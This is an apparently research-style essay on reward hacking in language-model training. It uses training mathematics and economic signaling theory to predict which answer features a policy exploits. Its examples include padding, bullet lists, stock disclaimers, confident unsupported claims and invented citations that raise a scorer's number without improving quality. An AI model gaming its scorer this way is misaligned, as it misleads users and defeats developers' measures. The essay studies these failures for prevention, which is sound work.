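# Which features of its answers a language model exploits: the cost of changing a feature and its link to quality

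## How a model is trained against a score, and what makes a feature cheap to change

Reward hacking occurs when a language model's training score rises but the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or falls. Developers train chatbots against scores because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. These scores respond to quality, but also to an answer's length, its layout, how sure it sounds and whether it cites anything, and a model can raise its score by changing any of these. One hypothesis is that models tend to exploit features that are easy for the model to change, that the scorer rewards and that are only weakly linked to quality. If that is right and those properties can be measured in advance, developers could predict the likely failures of a training run before paying for it.

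### The training loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from candidates weighted by probability, so asking it the same question sixteen times will produce sixteen somewhat different answers. Researchers call the model under training the policy, meaning the probability distribution over all the answers it might give to a prompt, and training shifts that distribution.

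At each step, the policy samples several answers to a question. A scorer, which may be another model, a checking program or a person, gives each answer a number. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable, and the next step starts from the updated policy. In the main training runs reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 in all.

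A common algorithm for the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It takes the scores of all the answers to one question, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the last gets a credit of about +1.4, the first about −1.4, and the middle two get zero. An answer therefore earns positive credit only if it scores above its group's average. If every answer in a group contains a bulleted list, the presence of a list can't account for any difference in their scores, so training on that group doesn't, on net, push the policy toward or away from using lists.

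*FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it does not distinguish a step that produced the result from one that merely accompanied it. If the best answer in a group is correct and also opens by complimenting the user, the compliment becomes likelier together with the reasoning. Features that accompany a high score by chance cancel out over many groups, because they appear in bad answers as often as in good ones. A feature that regularly accompanies high scores does not cancel out, even if the scorer gives it no credit. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls this second effect hitchhiking. Because of it, a feature's rise during training does not by itself prove that the scorer rewards that feature.

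The training formula can also make answers longer, even when the scorer doesn't favor length. The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each answer, so the longer a bad answer is, the less each of its tokens is penalized. *OR Else* (2026) mentions a later version of the algorithm that corrects a bias toward longer answers. To limit drift of any kind, GRPO includes a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference copy of itself. Developers choose the weight of this penalty, which was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*.

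### Where the score comes from

If a math problem has a known solution, a program can compare the policy's final answer with it. Open questions can't be checked this way, so developers have mostly used reward models or LLM judges.

A reward model is a network that gives an answer a single number as its score. It is trained on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better, and it learns to score the preferred answer higher. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers had an earlier model compare the answers in each pair four times in random order, and they kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear margin. They also made the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the dataset to try to reduce length's reward weight, which is how much the score rises when an answer gets longer and nothing else changes. They still used preference-based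 rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because they had found that more steps may lead to reward hacking.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the question, the answer and some grading instructions. The instructions are often a rubric, a checklist written for that one question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics of 7 to 20 items, labeled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and gave the labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In one version, the judge decides yes or no on each item, and the score is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies. In another, which did better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10. They argued for rubrics partly on the grounds that preference-trained reward models overfit to superficial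 features such as length and formatting. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional reward models with a rubric-guided judge, which is the policy itself.

But a rubric has reward weights too, and they are very uneven. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) sorted 12,956 rubric items by what the judge has to check. Items that reward an answer for containing something (a fact, a disclaimer, a kind of formatting) carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that require the judge to verify correctness, or that forbid something, carried 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, because an author can list what a good answer should mention but not all the ways an answer might be bloated, misleading or subtly false.

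### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a definition. It calls the reward used in training the proxy, and what the designer cares about the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies such that the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a three-room house whose owner values all the rooms equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

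They also proved that over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, every pair is hackable unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. In the classic measurement for language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgment and optimized against smaller reward models trained to imitate it. The true score, given by the large model, rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score, given by the smaller one, kept climbing.

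The theorem guarantees that some bad direction exists for almost any imperfect score, but it doesn't predict which of the many possible directions training will take. The cost hypothesis tries to predict this. It holds that exploitation will concentrate on features with a high reward weight, a weak link to quality and a low cost of change. The link to quality is weak when increasing the feature, with the rest of the answer fixed, changes true quality little or lowers it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) already relies on a similar idea when it explains that models produce padding and deferential formatting because these are easier to generate than improvements in the underlying reasoning.

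Whether one feature is cheaper to change than another must be measurable before the run. If the only evidence that a feature was cheap is that the policy ended up using it, no result could disprove the hypothesis.

### What cost consists of

Rarity is the easiest part of a feature's cost to measure, since one can sample answers from the untrained policy and count how many show the feature. Training can only make more likely what the policy already produces. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) ties the success of reinforcement learning to whether the starting model gives the desired behavior enough probability. Soubki and colleagues note the limiting case in a toy simulation, where a trait that no available answer shows cannot increase, whatever its correlation with reward. Rarity makes a large practical difference even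 well short of that limit. With 512 answers per step in groups of sixteen, a feature that half the answers show will appear in practically every group, next to answers that lack it, while a feature that one answer in a thousand shows will appear in about two steps out of five, usually in a single answer.

A feature can be hard to produce even if the policy often attempts it. For example, a policy may attempt a proof in every answer but complete very few. Soubki and colleagues trained a model of half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with a suggested option, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion on a fixed test set. A model can repeat the suggested letter without doing any arithmetic, and for one this small, working out (36 + 22) × 6 is plausibly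 a harder way to get the reward.

The last part of a feature's cost is what it displaces, since more of one thing in an answer tends to mean less of another. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with their stronger judge, a panel of models comparing answers without the rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher on completeness, on a seven-point scale, but 2.91 points lower on conciseness. Relevance fell by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. These losses made the answers worse for readers but had little effect on the policy's score, because the rubrics gave little weight to those qualities.

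When changing one feature of an answer displaces something else, the loss restrains training only if the scorer penalizes it, and developers can design the scorer to do so. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), an answer longer than 4,096 tokens loses reward in proportion to the excess, up to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192, so an answer of 6,144 tokens loses 0.25. A scorer that counts only errors can also encourage short answers. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) rewarded one model purely for avoiding unsupported statements, and the model's answers shrank sharply within a few steps, since a policy that says less has less to get wrong. Such a scorer applies no penalty even when almost everything useful disappears from an answer.

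A feature can have a low cost in one of these respects and a high cost in another. A nonsense password at the end of an answer is short and easy to write, but a policy will almost never sample it by chance. Long answers are common and easy to write, but they lower the score once a length penalty applies. Attempted proofs are common, but correct ones are hard to produce. A forecast that ranks features by starting frequency may therefore differ from one that ranks them by difficulty, and calling a feature "cheap" without saying in which respect hides this difference.

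### One answer, five features

Suppose someone asks whether coffee raises blood pressure, and the policy replies that caffeine can raise it for a few hours, that regular drinkers may see less of an effect, and that anyone worried should cut down. This is true, but it leaves out how large the rise is and whether it persists in people who drink coffee every day, which is probably what the person wanted to know.

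The policy can lengthen the answer simply by adding a paragraph on what blood pressure is and a closing restatement. It can also lengthen it by supplying the missing figures, but only if it has them. Both changes add words, so length and quality can be correlated across many ordinary answers even though padding any one of them doesn't improve it.

Bullets are even easier to add. They require only a mark and a line break before each of the three existing sentences, and they displace almost no text. A good list also sorts its material, here perhaps by separating the hours after a cup from the effect over years, but this answer doesn't contain enough to sort.

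A confident tone takes fewer words than a hedged one. Without "can" and "may", the reply states flatly that caffeine raises blood pressure and that regular drinkers see less of an effect. A policy with good evidence for both claims might write the same sentences, so a scorer that cannot check the claims cannot distinguish that policy from one that merely dropped the hedges. Wang and colleagues argue that when the evaluator rewards only answers that look logical, a confident fabrication will outscore an admission of uncertainty.

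The gap between appearance and substance is probably widest for citations. A model can write a plausible reference in a dozen or so tokens by combining a surname, a year and the name of a real cardiology journal. Checking a reference means searching for the paper, opening it and confirming that it supports the sentence. A model without a search tool can do none of this and must rely on recall. An invented reference is also close to equally easy to add to a bad answer and a good one. But answers to everyday questions may seldom include references, so this feature may be rare even though it is easy to produce.

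Training can increase or decrease hedging. A stock sentence saying that effects vary and that the reader should consult a doctor is as easy to add as it is to delete. A useful hedge would identify which claims are shaky, which requires the policy to have some estimate of its own reliability. Rubrics that reward safety language encourage the stock sentence, and Mahmoud and colleagues point out that boilerplate disclaimers can satisfy such items. If the scorer marks down indecision, training discourages the sentence instead. A forecast about hedging therefore has to start with what the scorer penalizes, because how easy hedges are to add or delete doesn't determine the direction by itself.

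The table sets out what the hypothesis would lead one to expect for a policy that already writes ordinary chat answers. **These are expectations to be tested, not findings.**

| Feature | The appearance | The substance | What could hold the appearance back | Expected movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Padding and restatement | The missing figures | A length penalty, or a charge for each unsupported claim | Up early |
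| Lists | Bullets before existing sentences | Material sorted into useful groups | Little room to rise if the policy already lists heavily | Up early, then flat |
| Hedging | A stock disclaimer | Doubt attached to the right claim | A scorer that prefers definite answers | Up or down, depending on the scorer |
| Confident tone | Deleting "can" and "may" | Evidence that justifies the certainty | A scorer that checks claims | Up where claims go unchecked |
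| Citations | A plausible reference | A source found, read and matched to the claim | Rarity at the start; a scorer that looks references up | Up, but later than length |

The citation row is the least certain of the five. It is based on the assumption that the rarity of citations at the start of training matters more than how easy they are to produce. Citations would be less rare at the start for a policy whose earlier training included many answers with references.

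## What the mathematics of training says about cost

Ranking citations below length relies on the assumption that a feature's rarity matters more than how easy it is to write. The usual training objective supports that assumption. When developers use a KL penalty, they train the policy to maximize its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy, where β is the penalty's weight. The divergence depends only on how much the probabilities of answers have changed. Training the policy to write a ten-word password therefore incurs the same penalty as training it to write a ten-page proof equally often, if the starting policy was equally unlikely to write either.

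### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let P₀(y) be the starting policy's probability of giving answer y to some prompt, and let r(y) be that answer's score. The policy that maximizes the objective is

Q(y) = P₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. For any policy P, one can rearrange the objective into β ln Z − β KL(P‖Q). P appears only in the KL term, which is zero when P equals Q and positive otherwise, so no policy does better than Q. The formula is the same for human preferences and for correctness checks, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the starting policy as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as the evidence that updates it.

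Suppose a scorer adds a bonus d to every answer that contains a citation, and that answers with and without citations otherwise score alike. Summing Q over the answers with a citation, and then over those without, shows that the bonus multiplies the odds of a citation by exp(d/β). If d is three times β, that factor is about 20. How common a feature becomes under this bonus then depends only on how common it was at the start. A feature that 30% of answers show at the start has odds of 3 to 7, which become about 60 to 7, or 90%. A feature that 0.1% of answers show has odds of 1 to 999, which become about 20 to 999, or 2%.

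To make a feature certain with the least divergence from the starting model, a policy drops every answer that lacks the feature and scales up the rest in proportion. Each remaining answer becomes 1/p times as likely, where p is the feature's starting frequency, so the divergence is ln(1/p) nats. This is 1.2 nats for the 30% feature and 6.9 for the 0.1% feature, and each tenfold drop in starting frequency adds 2.3 nats. With a bonus of 3β for each answer that has the feature, certainty is worth the penalty of 1.2β for the 30% feature but not the penalty of 6.9β for the 0.1% feature.

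A feature that is harder to produce has a lower p, and therefore a higher cost, provided that p counts only the answers in which the scorer credits the feature. Say a policy puts a reference in 5% of its answers, and one in fifty of those references is real and supports the claim. If the scorer credits any reference, the feature costs ln(20), or 3.0 nats. If the scorer looks references up, it credits only 0.1% of the answers, and the cost rises to 6.9 nats. When a feature displaces something else in the answer, p doesn't change, but d falls by however much the scorer deducts for the loss.

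### Features that vary by degree

Length and tone vary by degree, so they need a different version of the formula. Suppose the features of the starting policy's answers to one prompt follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix S, and the score r is a weighted sum of them with reward weights a. Multiplying that distribution by exp(r/β) leaves its covariance unchanged and moves its mean by S a/β. The cost of moving the mean by v is ½ v′S⁻¹v nats. For a single feature, this is half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations.

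Suppose answer length has a standard deviation of 100 tokens (a variance of 10,000), the reward weight is 0.01 per token and β is 0.5. The average answer then grows by 10,000 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 200 tokens. That is a shift of two standard deviations, which gives a KL divergence of 2 nats. The score rises by 2, and the penalty subtracts 1. If the standard deviation were only 20 tokens, the same scorer and β would lengthen answers by just 8 tokens, and a shift of 200 tokens would give a KL divergence of 50 nats. In this sense, the cost of changing a feature is low if the policy already varies it widely.

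Only variation between answers to the same prompt counts. A policy that always writes about 50 words on capitals and 800 on tax law has a large spread of lengths across the dataset, but it produces almost no long answers about capitals for training to favor. Estimating S before a run therefore requires sampling several answers to each prompt and measuring the spread within each set.

The off-diagonal entries of S also matter. A scorer that gives bullets no weight can still produce a policy that uses far more of them if bullets are correlated with length. Suppose the number of bullets per answer has a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.6 with length. When the average answer grows by 200 tokens, it also gains 3.6 bullets, which add nothing to the 2 nats. Lengthening answers by 200 tokens while holding the average number of bullets fixed would take 3.1 nats, so the penalty discourages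 separating the two.

If true quality is also a weighted sum of the features, with weights b, it changes by b′S a/β, which is its covariance with the score divided by β. As β falls, quality therefore either rises steadily or falls steadily, but Gao and colleagues measured a true score that rose and then fell. Reproducing their result requires a score or a measure of quality that is nonlinear in the features. For example, the first hundred extra tokens may supply missing figures and the next three hundred may be padding. The normal distribution is also an approximation. Lengths can't be negative and a few answers are very long, and with that kind of skew the shift can exceed S a/β, up to whatever limit the developers set on length.

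### How long a feature takes to grow

At the optimum, a feature that starts in 0.1% of answers needs a bonus of 6.9β to reach half of them. That is 0.28 at the β used in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.007 at the much lower β in *DeepSeek-R1*. These figures are only a rough guide because GRPO rescales scores before using them. But on a scale from 0 to 1, almost any flaw in a scorer adds more than 0.007 to the score of an answer that exploits it. Other developers leave the penalty out, so the optimum offers little protection in their runs, and the outcome depends on how far training gets toward it in the time available.

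The simplest model of that movement is the replicator equation, from the study of evolving populations. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) gives a form in which an action's share grows at a rate equal to the share times the gap between that action's payoff and the average. For a yes/no feature with share p and bonus d, the gap is (1 − p)d, so the growth rate is p(1 − p)d. After time t, the odds of the feature have grown by a factor of exp(dt). This is the formula for the KL optimum with t in place of 1/β, so under this model, training for longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

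Under the replicator equation, a feature that starts in a fraction p of answers takes time ln((1 − p)/p)/d to reach half of them, where d is its fitness advantage. That time is 0.85/d for a feature that starts at 30% and 6.9/d for one that starts at 0.1%, so with the same d, a feature 300 times rarer takes only about eight times as long.

That is probably far too fast for the rare feature. Standard policy-gradient training, the family to which GRPO belongs, changes an action's score in proportion to both its probability and its advantage. Hennes and colleagues identified this extra factor of p as the reason an improbable action can take very long to recover, even after it has become the best one. With two alternatives, their policy-gradient equation gives a growth rate of 2[p(1 − p)]²d, so the waiting time rises roughly as 1/p instead of ln(1/p).

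| Starting frequency | Cost of certainty (nats) | Frequency at the optimum when d/β = 3 | Waiting time to 50%, replicator (units of 1/d) | Waiting time to 50%, policy gradient (units of 1/d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.2 | 90% | 0.85 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 17% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 2% | 6.9 | 506 |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 | 0.002% | 13.8 | 500,000 |

The replicator equation holds exactly only if each update follows the natural gradient, which corrects for how strongly a change in parameters changes the output probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas and colleagues, 2026) calls the ordinary gradient a "warped" version of the natural gradient, and *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), which uses the replicator equation throughout, describes the equation as an idealized simplification. The two waiting times rank features in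 the same order when the features' bonuses are equal. They can give different orders for a rare feature with a large bonus and a common one with a small bonus, and here the evidence favors the slower law. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) planted strings in a policy's training data and found that exploitation began at a step roughly inversely proportional to exposure, which is the starting frequency multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate.

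The additional factor of p has another effect, perhaps the more important one for the cost hypothesis. Suppose a policy pads 30% of its answers, supplies the missing figures in 10% and does neither in the remaining 60%, and the scorer gives padding and figures the same bonus. Under the replicator equation, both grow in proportion and end at 75% and 25%. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that under ordinary gradient ascent, the ratio between two equally good options keeps widening in favor of the one that started ahead. With these numbers, their equations give 95% padding and 4% figures by the time the unrewarded answers have shrunk to about 1%. Padding, the easier feature to add, therefore displaces the figures even though the scorer rewards both equally.

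*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a policy trained without a KL penalty collapses onto the strategies that were most likely at the start. In this model, even a vanishingly small penalty prevents the collapse and preserves the starting proportions among the strategies that survive.

Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's starting dispositions shape reinforcement learning, simulated the case where the scorer does prefer one option. Its toy policy could attempt a task honestly, which worked 80% of the time, or use a hack that always worked. When the hack was rare enough at the start, the policy learned the honest approach first. It switched to the hack with more training, because under these equations the option with the highest reward always dominates eventually. The hack's low starting frequency only delayed the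 switch, so whether a feature counts as too costly to exploit depends on when training stops.

### Features too rare to appear in a batch

Both equations treat p as changing smoothly, but a batch contains a whole number of answers, so a rare feature may not appear in it. At 512 answers per step, a one-in-a-million feature appears about once in 2,000 steps. In a run of 1,700 steps, there is a 42% chance that the policy never produces it, and then its bonus has no effect. The replicator equation leaves out this possibility, so it can't be right when it predicts a wait only twice as long as that of a 0.1% feature.

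Once a rare feature appears, GRPO can reinforce it strongly. If one answer in a group of sixteen earns a bonus and the other fifteen tie, its normalized credit is √15, or about 3.9, whether the bonus is 0.01 or 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the other answers' scores already vary by about 0.2, however, a bonus of 0.1 adds only about 0.5 to the credit. Small flaws in a scorer therefore matter most on prompts where the policy's answers would otherwise score the same because all are right or all are wrong.

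Chance also affects which feature a model ends up exploiting. Geodesic repeatedly ran its simulation with two options that earned equal reward and started out equally likely. Different options came to dominate in different runs, depending on what the policy happened to sample early. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation. Hacks that stayed rare in the smooth version of the model sometimes took over in the sampled version after being sampled early by chance. A forecast for a single run should therefore give a probability for each feature, especially for features that a batch could easily include or miss.

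### Covariance and the Price equation

The growth rates and shifts above all involve a covariance. For a yes/no feature with a bonus d, p(1 − p)d is the covariance between showing the feature and the score, and S a is the list of each feature's covariances with a linear score. In 1970, the geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next, and Soubki and colleagues showed that it also describes a training step. Let ω be an answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Then

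change in the average trait = Cov(ω, trait) + average of (ω × change in the answer's own trait value).

The covariance is called selection, and the remaining term is called transmission. Transmission is zero for any trait that can be measured from the text alone, because an answer with three bullets has three bullets whichever version of the policy wrote it. It matters only for traits defined by a network's internal activity.

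Suppose a model has four equally likely answers of 150, 250, 200 and 400 tokens, and a training step multiplies their probabilities by factors ω of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The average length rises from 250 to 261.25 tokens, and this increase of 11.25 equals the covariance between ω and length. If a small step changes each answer's probability by a percentage proportional to its reward minus the average reward, ω is a linear function of reward, and the average of every trait changes in proportion to that trait's covariance with reward.

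Hitchhiking follows from the equation because a trait can spread without affecting the score. Soubki and colleagues built a simulation with 512 prompts and sixteen possible answers to each, in which the reward depended only on a hidden quality. They then gave the answers a trait that was more common among the good ones. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more frequent. When they instead made it more common among the bad answers, it became less frequent. Animal breeders have seen the same effect. In a Soviet experiment that began in 1959, foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears.

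Developers can use this to divide a predicted rise into its parts before training. A feature's covariance with a linear score is its own reward weight times its variance, plus a contribution from each other rewarded feature that tends to occur with it. Developers can estimate the reward weights with counterfactual pairs, which change one feature of an answer and hold the rest fixed, and the covariances by sampling the starting policy. In the length example, the whole gain of 3.6 bullets came from their correlation with length. Removing bullets from answers and rescoring the answers would have shown no reward for bullets, so a forecast based only on such edits would have missed the rise.

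The Price equation is of limited use as a forecast, though, because nobody knows ω until the step is over. It is an identity, true of any update to any network, so it can't rule anything out in advance. Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting mechanism, and it tracked measured changes closely in their tests on small language models. The covariance between each feature and the score under the starting policy is available beforehand, and it gives the direction and relative speed of the first steps. Later the covariances change, and a feature that appears in every answer has no variance left and stops rising.

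### Scoring errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty restrains rare features because it subtracts β ln(1/p) from the score for a feature with probability p. The penalty fails if a scorer overrates some answers by more than the amount subtracted for their rarity. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this can happen. It treats the score as true quality plus an error, and calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential.

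Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. Raising their frequency to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score and about 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. A policy can gain as much by raising the frequency of errors above 1,000,000 to one in 100,000 answers, which adds only about 0.0003 nats. If the chance of an error larger than t were exp(−t) instead, each of these changes would add about 10 nats. With heavy tails, the size of the error grows faster than the logarithm of its rarity, so however large β is, some answers are rare enough that the gain in score exceeds the penalty.

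Kwa and colleagues proved that when the error in the score is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy. Because such a policy gives nearly the same answers as the starting one, its true quality is no better. How often a feature appears in the starting policy's answers would be a poor guide to whether it gets exploited, since the exploited answers are among the rarest. But the proof shows only that these policies exist. To find one, training would first have to sample a one-in-a-billion answer, which takes about two million steps on average at 512 answers per step.

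Their measurements suggest that the reward models of the time did not have this problem. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and used one of the two to score 16,000 answers from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched directly for token sequences that the larger reward model would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence they found earned only a small reward, and its probability p under the chat model was so low that ln(1/p) was about 1,340. A policy that used this sequence in 1% of its answers would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03.

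A limit on the score removes the heavy tail. A judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 has such a limit, and GRPO's normalization has a similar effect, since no answer in a group of sixteen can receive a credit above √15. But a limit does not fix a scoring flaw that adds half a point to any padded answer. For rubric-trained chatbots, these ordinary flaws seem more pressing than heavy tails.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that a score is safe either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under optimization, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors depend on quality. In their example, errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for middling answers. Nearly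 all the answers with extreme scores are then middling ones with large errors in their favor, so selecting harder for score brings average quality back to where it started. An LLM judge that is reliable on clearly good answers and erratic on mediocre ones would behave similarly. Predicting how optimization affects quality therefore requires knowing which answers the scorer misjudges, as well as how often.

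### Shared parameters

The formula for Q assumes that training can set the probability of each answer to each prompt separately. Training can't do this with a network, because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Cheng and colleagues analyzed a simplified policy that picks a strategy from a fixed library, using a fixed numerical description of the prompt. If training on one prompt multiplies the odds of a strategy by some factor, the odds on a new prompt are multiplied by that factor raised to a power. The power measures how much the two prompts' descriptions overlap. When there are several training prompts, their effects multiply.

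Their result applies to the 0.1% feature from earlier, which a bonus of 3β raises to 2% on each training prompt. Suppose a prompt outside the training set has an overlap of 0.5 with four of those prompts. The feature's odds on the new prompt grow by exp(3 × 0.5 × 4), or about 400, so it appears in 29% of answers, far more than on any training prompt. If the overlap were negative, the feature would become rarer. The cost of a feature on one prompt thus depends on which other prompts are in the training set.

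Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate a mixture of twenty policies, each of which answered science questions under three of six labels and refused under the other three. They then rewarded correct answers under labels A, D and F only. Accuracy rose to roughly 60% under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E, although no reward had discouraged answering there. Only one of the twenty policies answered under all three rewarded labels, so reinforcing it also reinforced its refusals under the other three. This is hitchhiking across prompts, which a covariance measured only on the training prompts would not have revealed.

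Shared parameters also make a feature's starting frequency harder to measure. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and sampled sixteen answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The trained model used fewer methods per question, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24 before. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's sixteen answers to the same question. Training on other questions may have made those methods more likely, or the original model may have already used them at low frequency. Sixteen answers are too few to distinguish these explanations, because a method used in 5% of answers has a 44% chance of not appearing among them. For a feature that occurs in 0.1% of answers, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 answers.

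## What economic theory says about cheap and costly signals

In the mathematics of training, a feature's cost is essentially how rarely the policy shows it. Economists usually use "cost" to mean the money, time or effort that a job applicant, teacher or borrower spends to look better on some measure. Their models also separate how much a feature costs from how much it reveals about quality, a distinction the cost hypothesis needs. A scorer can learn from a feature only if it costs less in a good answer than in a bad one.

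### When a signal separates good from bad

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) models employers who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In his example, weaker workers are worth 1 to an employer and stronger workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers 0.5, and it makes nobody more productive. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches some bar and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the bar is worth 1. If the bar is 1.5 units, a weaker worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so only the stronger workers, who spend 0.75, get the education. Any bar between 1 and 2 separates the groups in this way. Employers then find that the educated workers are in fact worth more.

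If education cost both groups 1 per unit, everyone would meet a requirement below 1 unit and nobody would meet one above it, so employers would learn nothing from education in either case. Raising the cost to 10 per unit for both groups would only move the dividing line to 0.1 units. Spence's critical assumption was therefore that signaling costs fall as productivity rises. He counted time and psychic strain as costs, and noted that a characteristic can be informative for some jobs and not for others.

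The same test distinguishes citations that the scorer verifies from those it doesn't. Suppose a citation earns 1 point, and a length penalty deducts 0.1 points for every search the policy runs. If the scorer only looks for a reference, the policy can invent one and lose perhaps 0.02 points, whether its claim is true or false, so it will attach references to everything. If the scorer opens the source and confirms that it supports the claim, the policy might need three searches to support a true claim and thirty to find anything that supports a false one. The penalties would be 0.3 and 3 points, so the policy would gain from citing sources only for true claims.

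A scorer could also check only that the cited paper exists. Finding some real paper on the topic might take two searches, or 0.2 points, whether the claim is true or false. The citation would then cost ten times as much as an invented one and be no more informative. Raising a feature's cost may slow its spread during training, but the feature becomes a sign of quality only if the cost rises more for bad answers. Even a full check is less useful when published papers support a popular error.

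Most of the other features from the coffee example fail the test, because padding, bullets and the deletion of "may" take about the same number of tokens in a right answer as in a wrong one. Spence used the term "indices" for characteristics that an applicant can't change, such as age. An answer has no indices because the policy generates every token, so a scorer that reads only the text has to rely on signals the policy can change.

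### Effort moves to what is measured

Most jobs involve several tasks, and more effort on one usually means less on another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop fostering curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the basic skills on the tests. In the model, a worker divides effort among tasks, the employer pays for whatever it can measure, and more effort on one task can make effort on another harder for the worker.

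Suppose an extra unit of either kind of teaching is worth 1 to the school, and tests measure basic skills perfectly and other skills not at all. If each extra unit of basic teaching displaces half a unit of the other kind, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a best bonus of 0.5. The best bonus falls to zero as the displacement approaches one for one. If basic teaching instead makes the other kind easier, so that each extra unit adds half a unit of it, the best bonus rises to 1.5. So the right reward for a measured feature depends on what it displaces as well as on its own value.

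They also proved a more extreme result about a homeowner and a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care goes into it, and a job done without care is worth nothing. Any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor focus only on speed, so the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes the contractor will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks.

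For a language model, the closest equivalent of a fixed wage is to stop training on the score and rely on whatever the policy already does well. DeepSeek-AI compromised by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps. The shared resource in an answer is mainly its length, and the economic model fits the medical policy well, since that policy's answers became more complete but less concise and relevant.

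As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Developers could similarly train separate policies for mathematics and open-ended writing. In a single policy, training on either one would also affect the other, because all prompts share the same parameters.

A measure can also be flawed even when it covers everything the worker does. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) showed that contracts that pay for something other than the employer's real objective generally fall short of the ideal, even when the worker is indifferent to risk. He also showed that the size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

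For example, suppose a writer can add missing figures, worth 1 per unit to the reader, or padding, worth nothing. The employer pays by the word, at a full rate of 1 per unit of either, and producing x units of either costs the writer x²/2. At the full rate, the writer produces one unit of each, so the value and the cost are both 1 and there is no surplus. At half the rate, the writer produces half a unit of each, for a value of 0.5, a cost of 0.25 and a surplus of 0.25. If the employer could pay the full rate for figures alone, the surplus would be 0.5.

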